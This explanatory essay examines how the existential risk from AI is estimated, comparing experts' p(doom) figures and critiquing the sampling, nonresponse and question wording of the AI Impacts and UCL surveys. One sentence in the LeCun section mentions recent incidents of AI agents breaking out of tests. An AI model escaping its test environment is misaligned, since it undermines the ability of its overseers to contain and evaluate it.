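# Who assesses the existential risk from AI, and whether expert assessments are balanced

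## What is being judged, who judges it, and what balance means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects or control. Estimates of this risk now appear in news reports and political debates, often as a single percentage, which people in the field call p(doom), for "probability of doom". No such catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases, and each estimate is the judgement of a person or group.

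Readers are likely to encounter the subject through claims such as "experts say 5%" or "a researcher says over 10%". The 5% is usually the median answer from a 2023 survey of authors at AI conferences. The "over 10%" comes from a September 2026 post on X by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the full post, in which Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

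That sentence specifies an outcome (everyone dies), a period (to about 2036) and a speaker (Hubinger, who was not reporting a survey). All three are easily lost or changed when the claim is repeated. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and had written of "the end of the decade" in a post. Within days Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated the figure as a chance of destruction by 2030. This leaves less than half the time for the same event, so the restated claim is much stronger than Hubinger's.

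### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction is the clearest case. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future.

A global catastrophe, by contrast, is an event that kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. Definitions of this vary too. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and they include mass unemployment among their examples. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of experts and forecasters, counts only deaths and requires that more than 10% of people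 die within five years.

Extinction and permanent disempowerment exclude each other as final states, so the probability of existential catastrophe is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who gives 4% to extinction and 6% to disempowerment gives 10% to existential catastrophe, and a journalist who reports "10% for extinction" has more than doubled that person's estimate of extinction. Sudden extinction would also be a global catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than global catastrophe. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so one can infer little about its probability from a low estimate for mass death.

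Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, has given different numbers for different outcomes. In 2023 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, the figure in the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). That spring he also gave a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, by whatever route, within ten years of building powerful AI. The two estimates are consistent, but both are sometimes quoted as his p(doom). In September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which Chivers (2026) reported under a headline about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

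Speakers' words do not always show which outcome they mean. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI, while Grey and Segerie also use it for disempowerment and totalitarian rule that cannot be removed. When Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. Ord's definition offers an answer, but Marks's readers could not know whether Marks was using it.

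Dates and conditions matter as much. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) typically means extinction within this century, but that some people mean the probability of extinction *given* the arrival of transformative AI, which they define as AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans. Leaving other routes aside, the two are linked like this:

P(extinction by 2100) = P(transformative AI by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, given transformative AI)

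A person who thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of causing extinction if it does, can truthfully report either the conditional risk of 20% or the overall risk of 10%. The starkest warnings are often conditional. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers use anything like current methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. Someone could agree with this and still think extinction unlikely, because they expect that nobody will build such a system or that the methods will improve first.

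### Who produces the estimates

Company leaders and staff, including Hubinger and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, are currently the most quoted judges. Academic AI researchers publish on AI systems or build them, and many have never studied the risks. AI safety specialists work on those risks full time in companies, universities and non-profits.

Forecasters' expertise is in a method of prediction rather than in a subject such as AI. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock responded to vague expert predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting for the result. People with unusually accurate records on short-range questions of this kind are known as superforecasters. Harford observes that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of extinction. Tetlock is now part of a project called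 the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI programs forecast disasters of many sizes, and people will be able to check the forecasts of the smaller ones.

Specialists in other fields have also begun to comment on the risk. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety, while saying that he is no expert and does not know how worried to be. Official panels assess the risk too, such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report's 2026 edition found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. That finding gives no probability that future systems could do so.

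The groups overlap. Hubinger is both a safety specialist and a company employee. Christiano has been a researcher at OpenAI and a safety official at the US Commerce Department, and he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. A label such as "former government safety official" can be accurate but omit his ties to OpenAI, which a reader would most like to know about.

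### From near zero to near certainty

Lists of p(doom) figures tend to mix old numbers with new ones. The best-known low figure, under 0.01%, comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on neural networks. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported it in 2024, when LeCun was still at Meta. He has since founded AMI Labs, and in recent interviews he has given his view without a number. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The interview's headline was *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, but in the interview "zero concerns" referred to recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of tests.

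Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, is at the other end. TechRadar gave his figure as 99.999999% in 2024, Axios gave 99.99% in September 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) gave 99.9% within a century. These figures imply survival chances of one in 100 million, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those odds, so "near certain" conveys as much as the digits do.

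Many lists give an undated "over 95%" for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he should be held to the conditional claim in *The Problem*, which he co-wrote. Nate Soares, the institute's president and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has recently gone further and given a date, in an interview with Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

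The table includes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 warning of the dangers of AI. It also includes Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, who spoke to Royle (2026) for *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*.

| Judge | Estimate | Outcome | Period | When and where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
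| Yann LeCun | no number; not worried "at all" | AI wipes out humanity | none given | October 2026, Forlini |
| Lila Ibrahim | "not zero" | human extinction | none given | August 2026, Royle |
| AI programs of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook | under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | by 2030; by 2050 | October 2026, Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | three decades | August 2026, Royle |
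| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | to about 2036 | September 2026, Marcus |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | said in 2025; Axios |
| Nate Soares | over 50% | humanity does not have ten years left | to about 2036 | October 2026, Gioino |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | human extinction | a century | October 2026, IBTimes UK |

Amodei's 25% is higher than Hinton's figure, but it comes without a definition or a date, so it is unclear whether the two disagree. Hubinger's estimate can be roughly compared with Hinton's by assuming, only for the arithmetic, that the risk is the same in every decade. A 10% risk per decade comes to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over three decades, so Hubinger's "over 10%" is the more pessimistic estimate, although it looks milder. Hinton and the forecasting programs do disagree. The programs give a probability of under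 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Hinton gives at least twice that to the death of everyone over a period only a few years longer.

Hinton has also given other numbers. Bensinger and colleagues quote him at 10% within 20 years, and elsewhere at more than 50%. In 2024 he explained that the higher figure was his own impression, and that he lowered it to 10–20% to account for other people's views. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

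Some critics conclude that people should stop giving numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's title implies expertise, when no established field has a record of predicting such an event. This is a fair warning about how the public hears these figures, but a weaker argument for not giving them. Ibrahim's "not zero" could mean a chance of one in a million or one in two, while people who give a number with an outcome and a date at least make clear what they believe.

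### The 2023 statement

Expert concern about extinction became prominent on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 people had signed it by its release, according to Fortune (2023). Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with philosophers, economists and climate scientists. Leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, did not sign.

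The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. They succeeded. But the one-sentence statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 90%. Ibrahim signed it. The signatures are good evidence that some eminent researchers are seriously concerned, but they don't show what share of the field is, because nobody counted the experts who read the statement and didn't sign.

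### Three senses of "balanced"

People who call an assessment balanced, or complain that it is not, may have any of three things in mind.

One kind of balance is representation, which means that the people whose answers count should hold the same range of views as the relevant experts, in about the same proportions. This requires deciding who the relevant experts are, which is disputed.

Balance can also mean freedom from distorting interests. LeCun told Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026) that the heads of AI companies have a "vested interest" in talking up the power of their products. He is himself executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to those products. These interests do not make either side wrong, but a reader who discounts one side's claims because of them should also discount the other's.

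The last sense of balance is whether the relevant disciplines and risks get enough attention. Marcus doubts that people at the AI companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field, particularly about war, and such a gap would affect the quality of their estimates of extinction risk. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI. This objection is about how much of the conversation extinction deserves, so it could be right even if every estimate were sound.

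An assessment can be balanced in one respect and unbalanced in another. The 2023 statement drew on many disciplines, but only people who agreed with it signed, and several of them ran AI companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. That removes much of the reason to suspect a financial motive, but he is still one person with about three years in the industry. A survey answered by every AI researcher would represent that profession perfectly but might still include hardly anyone who understands epidemics.

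### Median, mean and the people who do not answer

Survey results usually come as a median or a mean. Suppose ten researchers receive a questionnaire on the chance of extinction, and their private estimates are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Five reply, with estimates of 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 per cent.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, here 78 ÷ 5, or 15.6%. Both correctly summarize the same five replies, and a newspaper could report either as what experts think. If the most worried respondent had answered 100% instead of 50%, the mean would have risen to 25.6% and the median would have stayed the same. Because extreme answers have little effect on the median, a reader who sees only "5%" can't tell that two of the five respondents said 20% or more.

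Among all ten researchers, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.1%. These differ from the published figures because of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey think differently from those who do not. In this example, the worried researchers were more willing to reply. The less worried could just as easily have been more willing, and a low response rate does no harm if the half who did not reply think like those who did. It is impossible to tell from the replies alone which of these has happened.

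For a reader who has been handed a figure, the checks follow in this order:

1. Find out whom the researchers asked, and who answered.
2. Read the exact question, with its outcome, date, conditions and answer format.
3. Decide what kind of expertise the question calls for.
4. Look at how well these judges have predicted before, and whether debate with opponents has changed their minds.
5. Allow for money and employment in AI companies.
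6. Allow for how people become AI safety specialists, or critics of them, in the first place.
7. Ask specialists in other fields about the parts of the problem they know.
8. Combine the judgements that remain, including the ones that conflict, and only then decide how much weight the figure can bear.

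## Finding out who was asked and who answered

The familiar 5% figure comes from researchers who had published at a leading AI venue in 2022 and answered an emailed questionnaire in October 2023. A different list of people or a different email could have produced a different number, and an older, much smaller survey gives an idea of how different.

### One questionnaire, four groups

In 2012 and 2013, the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups of people. They asked everyone to assume that machines would some day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to assign probabilities adding up to 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst option was "extremely bad", meaning existential catastrophe. The averages below come from their 2016 paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. AGI stands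 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across nearly all cognitive work.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
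| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |

The people at the AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe a probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. A newspaper could have cited this same survey to report either 6% or 24% as the view of AI experts.

The published average for all respondents was 18%, which depends heavily on who chose to reply. People from the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but more than two fifths of those who replied. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower the average to about 12%, assuming that the people who didn't reply held similar views to those in their group who did.

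The higher a group's response rate in the table, the more worried the group was. Four groups are too few to prove anything, and people who travel to a meeting about AGI may be both more worried and more willing to fill in a survey. But we would expect this pattern if worried people were more likely to respond, which is the main complaint about the later surveys.

Müller and Bostrom saw that people who doubt the value of such a survey tend not to answer it, so their invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided". But the same letter said the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Anyone who disliked the book's line of argument could see from the title how their answers would be used.

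### Two lists of AI researchers

Later surveys replaced small, hand-picked groups with long lists of published authors. The two largest come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that studies the future of AI, and from University College London (UCL).

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the 5% comes from the 2023 round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked.

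To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the researchers first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another random 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It gave some of the researchers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

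For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the UCL team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew its sample from arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. The team gathered 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories. The papers had 165,226 different authors, and in June 2024 the team invited a random 99,516 of them to take part. It offered no payment and sent two reminders.

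These lists define "AI researcher" differently. The AI Impacts list includes only people who published at a leading venue within a single year. The UCL list required only one AI-related paper in four years, so it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of the UCL respondents described their job as mostly involving AI, while about one in twenty said it involved AI only slightly or not at all. The AI Impacts list is better for learning what people at the technical centre of the field think, and the UCL list is better for learning what everyone who works with AI thinks. Neither list includes people who build AI systems but do not publish.

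Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues show that expanding the survey from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023 hardly affected the answers, because authors from the old and new venues held similar views. But all four new venues were also technical, so this does not answer Mitchell's objection.

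### Why one survey has two response rates

Some accounts of the UCL survey give a response rate of 7.6% and others give 4%. Both are right, because people dropped out at several stages and each figure counts those remaining at a different stage.

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 at working addresses | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
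| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

O'Donovan and colleagues count the 7,595 people who started the survey. The lower figure is based on the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed, after excluding unfinished questionnaires and those without a "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question, including those who did not finish.

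In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, compares its 15% response rate with UCL's 4%. The comparison slightly favors her survey because it uses a lenient count for AI Impacts and a strict one for UCL. Counting only people who finished, the rates are 14.4% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts also leaves bounced emails out of its total, and including them would lower its rate to 13.2%. On any of these counts, AI Impacts persuaded a much larger share of its list to take part than UCL did.

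Grace also complains that the UCL team was not transparent about how it chose its population. That may have been a fair criticism of an earlier report, but the 2026 paper reports the categories, the dates and the random draw. Her other complaint, that the team does not appear to have tried to measure non-response bias, is more serious.

Neither response rate is unusual for a survey, but a normal rate can still leave room for a large error. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, they expected about 10% for a list as long as theirs. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 327 people out of 6,323 answered, or 5%.

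### A refusal, a regret and an unanswered email

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey. According to Scientific American, he read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that, for some, respondents had to assume that an AI better than people at every task would arrive. He was not against worrying about AI, but he wanted each risk analyzed carefully instead of guessed at.

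Enough refusals like his would make the field look more worried than it is, whether or not his reasons are good. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post announcing the results, argued more generally that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about the risks. The commenter said these researchers may therefore not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently from those who did.

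The 2,778 respondents include at least one critic of the survey, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam. He later regretted answering because he thought the questionnaire encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email asking her to do extra work. She suspected that junior people would be more likely to respond because they get less email.

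Grace and colleagues tested for such differences by looking up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Mitchell was right about who responds, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. People in Asia were 84% as likely. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common.

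These gaps distort the result only if the missing groups hold different views. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median for extinction or a similar catastrophe, 5%. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a higher median, 10%, so the shortage of people from Asia probably lowered the overall figure. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, but they make up only about a tenth of the field.

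The role of seniority is less clear. In the whole sample, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, as did 59% of people with 1,000 or more citations. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. But among those who had spent 20 years or more in their field, the share was 48%, which puts that group's median below 5%. This is a modest gap in the direction Mitchell suspected.

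All these comparisons use public information about researchers, such as age, sex, country and employer. They can't show whether, among researchers who match on those traits, the ones who doubt the risk were less likely to respond.

### How much the silence could hide

It is possible to work out the most that non-response could do to the result. For each researcher, ask only whether they would give 5% or more to extinction or a similar catastrophe. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents would, so take the share among them as exactly half. With a response rate of 15%, the share in the whole population is

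share of everyone = 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × (share of the silent)

The share of everyone asked who would have said 5% or more could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the people who didn't respond would have said so, to 92.5%, if all of them would have. The survey data can't narrow that range without some assumption about how those people would have answered.

The range is 85 percentage points wide because 85% of the people asked did not answer, and surveying more people at the same response rate would not narrow it. The usual margin of error for 2,778 answers is about plus or minus two points, but that covers only the chance variation in a random sample. AI Impacts answers the question "Is the survey small?" by saying that it was the largest of its kind, which is true, but the survey's size does not reduce the uncertainty from nonresponse.

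The same commenter under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested inviting perhaps 4,000 people at random and paying each $100. If half of them replied, the survey would have fewer answers, but the range would shrink to between 25% and 75%. Getting half to reply would be difficult, though. The survey team had already tried offering $100, and if anything the response rate fell.

Nonresponse leaves even more uncertainty in the UCL survey, which people often quote against the AI Impacts result. Only 3% of those who named their greatest worry about AI named existential risk. Fewer than 4% of the people invited wrote an answer to that question, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%. Nobody believes the upper figure, but a reader who rejects the AI Impacts survey for its response rate alone has to reject this one too.

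### Testing Grace's replies

Grace has three main replies to the charge that worried people were more likely to answer. All three use data from people who at least opened the survey, so they can't change the outer limits of 7.5% and 92.5%, but they can make parts of the range less believable.

Grace replies that hardly anyone dropped out. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Far fewer than 2,778 people answered each version of the extinction question because the team assigned the versions at random to keep the questionnaire short. Some critics had mistaken this for drop-out. Grace also calculates that in the worst case, where the least worried 5% gave up before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question, the median would still be 5%.

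This rules out the idea that doubters quit partway through. Grace also takes it as evidence that not many people avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, since otherwise many of those who met such questions unprepared would have quit. That inference is weaker than it looks, because someone who is ten minutes into a questionnaire and will get $50 for finishing it has a reason to continue that someone looking at an unopened email does not.

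It also leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, which is roughly what Dietterich did. They could see at most three pages of questions before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left for other reasons. The median would still be at least 5% if many of them had left because they were sceptical and would have said less than 5%. If all 492 had, the share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome would drop from 58% to about 49%, just enough to put the median below 5%.

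The reply holds for 2023 but holds less well for 2022, when 738 people responded and only 536 of them (73%) finished. The often-repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction comes from the 2022 survey, in which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. That share was 38% in 2023.

In her reply about enthusiasts, Grace concedes that AI safety specialists are probably more likely to take part, and a few people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, an option defined in the survey as "a particular interest of mine". Nearly all safety specialists would choose that option, so they can't make up much more than a tenth of the sample.

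Even if everyone in that tenth gave 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, and we removed them all, 53% of the remaining respondents would have done the same. That is still over half, so the median can't be the result of too many enthusiasts answering. It could still be the result of too few sceptics answering, which we can't check by counting enthusiasts.

There is very little evidence on sceptics. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take part. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including a push to slow AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic" ones. Suppose that one in six of the people who didn't respond refused on principle and would have said less than 5%, and that the rest thought like the respondents. The 58% would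 then fall to just under 50%. Twelve replies are too few to establish whether one in six is right, but the calculation shows that a fairly small proportion of refusers would matter.

Her best reply is about people who had barely considered the subject. One group of respondents said they had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "very little" thought ("I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"). Their median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median among people who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey out of passion for it, so money or a wish to help is a likelier motive for this group.

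If the people who didn't respond resemble these respondents, the published median is about right, but they may not. A researcher who has hardly thought about the subject but is happy to give an opinion on the future of AI could differ from one who finds all such forecasts silly. Neither group includes researchers who have thought hard about extinction and dismissed it. The reassurance also relies on the people with the least considered views, since their answers are the least open to the charge of bias. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether people who had thought more gave a higher figure because they understood the risk better or because worry had led them to think about it.

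Some smaller pieces of evidence also support Grace. Recognising AI Impacts, or knowing who funds it, might have affected who replied. Its backers include Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and critics told Scientific American that such links may have shaped the questions. But in 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and some with no logo. Between 8% and 9% of people replied to each version. (She calls this "not a careful scientific experiment".) The 2016 survey, sent when few people had heard of AI Impacts, had a somewhat higher response rate, and the median probability its respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was also 5%.

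### If 30% of the silent would have said 5% or more

These replies make the bottom of the range very hard to believe. For the true share to be 7.5%, every researcher who didn't respond would have to give less than 5%, yet half of the respondents who had barely considered the matter gave 5% or more. The top of the range is no more credible. That leaves a wide span of values in between, and the survey can't show which is correct.

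If 30% of the people who didn't respond put the risk at 5% or more, which is a deliberately low guess, the share among everyone asked is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%. "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more" would then become "a third", and the median for the field would be below 5%, though this calculation doesn't show how far below.

For only 30% of non-respondents to have put the risk at 5% or more, they must differ from the respondents, who split evenly above and below that level. For example, two in five non-respondents might all have said less than 5%, with the rest splitting evenly as the respondents did. That is a lot of scepticism among people whose invitation did not mention risk, and many of them presumably never read it. So 30% looks too low, but it is not absurd, and someone who believes it can point to Dietterich.

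How much the missing answers matter depends on the claim. "The median AI researcher puts the risk at 5%" is false if even slightly fewer than half of the people who didn't answer put it that high. "A substantial minority of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more" still holds, since even the low guess makes that minority about 6,000 of the 18,459 people the survey reached. The claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously is false whatever the people who didn't answer think, and Grace says that refuting it was one of her reasons for running the survey.

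### Newer surveys

These surveys are older than their publication dates suggest. Grace and colleagues published their journal article in October 2025, but their respondents answered in October 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues published their results in March 2026, using answers from the summer of 2024. Neither survey can show any change in researchers' views over the past two years.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and the results would help somewhat. Grace wrote in her October 2025 reply to critics that they were "coming soon". AI Impacts had not posted them on the front page of its blog by January 2026, and the words "coming soon" were still in her reply in June 2026.

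*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Searches found no primary report, so the survey's sample and response rate remain unknown.

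## Reading the question behind the answer

The 5% from the AI Impacts survey and the 3% from the UCL survey measure different things, though people who argue about AI risk often quote one against the other. The 5% is a median probability, while the 3% is the share of respondents who named existential risk as their greatest worry, so the same group of researchers could produce both figures.

Surveys of AI experts use three kinds of question. Probability questions ask how likely an outcome is. Open questions let respondents answer in their own words, for instance about what worries them most. Attitude scales offer a few fixed answers, such as "more excited than concerned", and show whether respondents feel good or bad about AI overall. Only a probability question can produce a figure for the risk of extinction, and that figure depends on how the question is worded.

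### Four versions of one question

In 2023 AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would some day exist, with machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Near the end, each respondent also received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction itself. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last kept the general wording and added "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues report these results:

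| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effect, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

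The second row looks wrong. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a catastrophe, since people could also use an AI that they fully control to make a pathogen or to keep a dictator in power for ever. For any one person,

P(catastrophe from AI) = P(catastrophe through loss of control) + P(catastrophe from AI by other routes)

so the answer to the narrower question can't be higher than the answer to the general one. Someone who gave 5% to the general question and 10% to the narrower one would be contradicting themselves. No respondent did this, because nobody saw more than one of the three versions.

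Luck in who was in each group probably doesn't explain the whole gap between their answers. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, while chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points between groups of this size with answers this spread out. AI Impacts also got medians of 5% and 10% from the same two questions in 2022.

A likelier cause is that the narrower question describes how the catastrophe would happen, which makes it easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect in the early 1980s, when one group of people gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than another group gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

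The doubling of the median also exaggerates how much the answers changed, since the mean rose by only about a fifth. In the general version, at least half of the respondents said 5% or less and 47% said 10% or more, so hardly anyone chose a number in between. The median therefore doubles if a few respondents in every hundred move from 5% to 10%.

The last row of the table is harder to explain away. "Extremely bad" outcomes should be at least as probable as extinction or disempowerment, particularly when respondents must assume that very powerful machines will exist. Yet the mean estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, compared with 14 to 19% for the questions about extinction, and this time the same people answered both kinds of question.

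Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", or expected a catastrophe from weaker AI. The format probably mattered too. It is harder to give extinction 50% when the rest must be split among four other outcomes than when extinction is the only outcome to estimate.

### What the 5% leaves out

Gizmodo reported that, according to leading AI scientists, there is "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% is the median answer to the questions that did not specify loss of control; the median for the question that did was 10%. All three versions of the question also counted permanent disempowerment, which humanity would survive. Gizmodo could accurately have reported that half of the researchers who answered put the chance of AI causing extinction, or an equally severe and permanent loss of power, at 5% or more.

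Nobody can work out how much of the 5% is for extinction alone. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses. She says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part, because several respondents wrote in about other outcomes and AI researchers seem to talk more about those. She included disempowerment to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity. That is a sensible question, but the answers can't support a headline about everyone dying.

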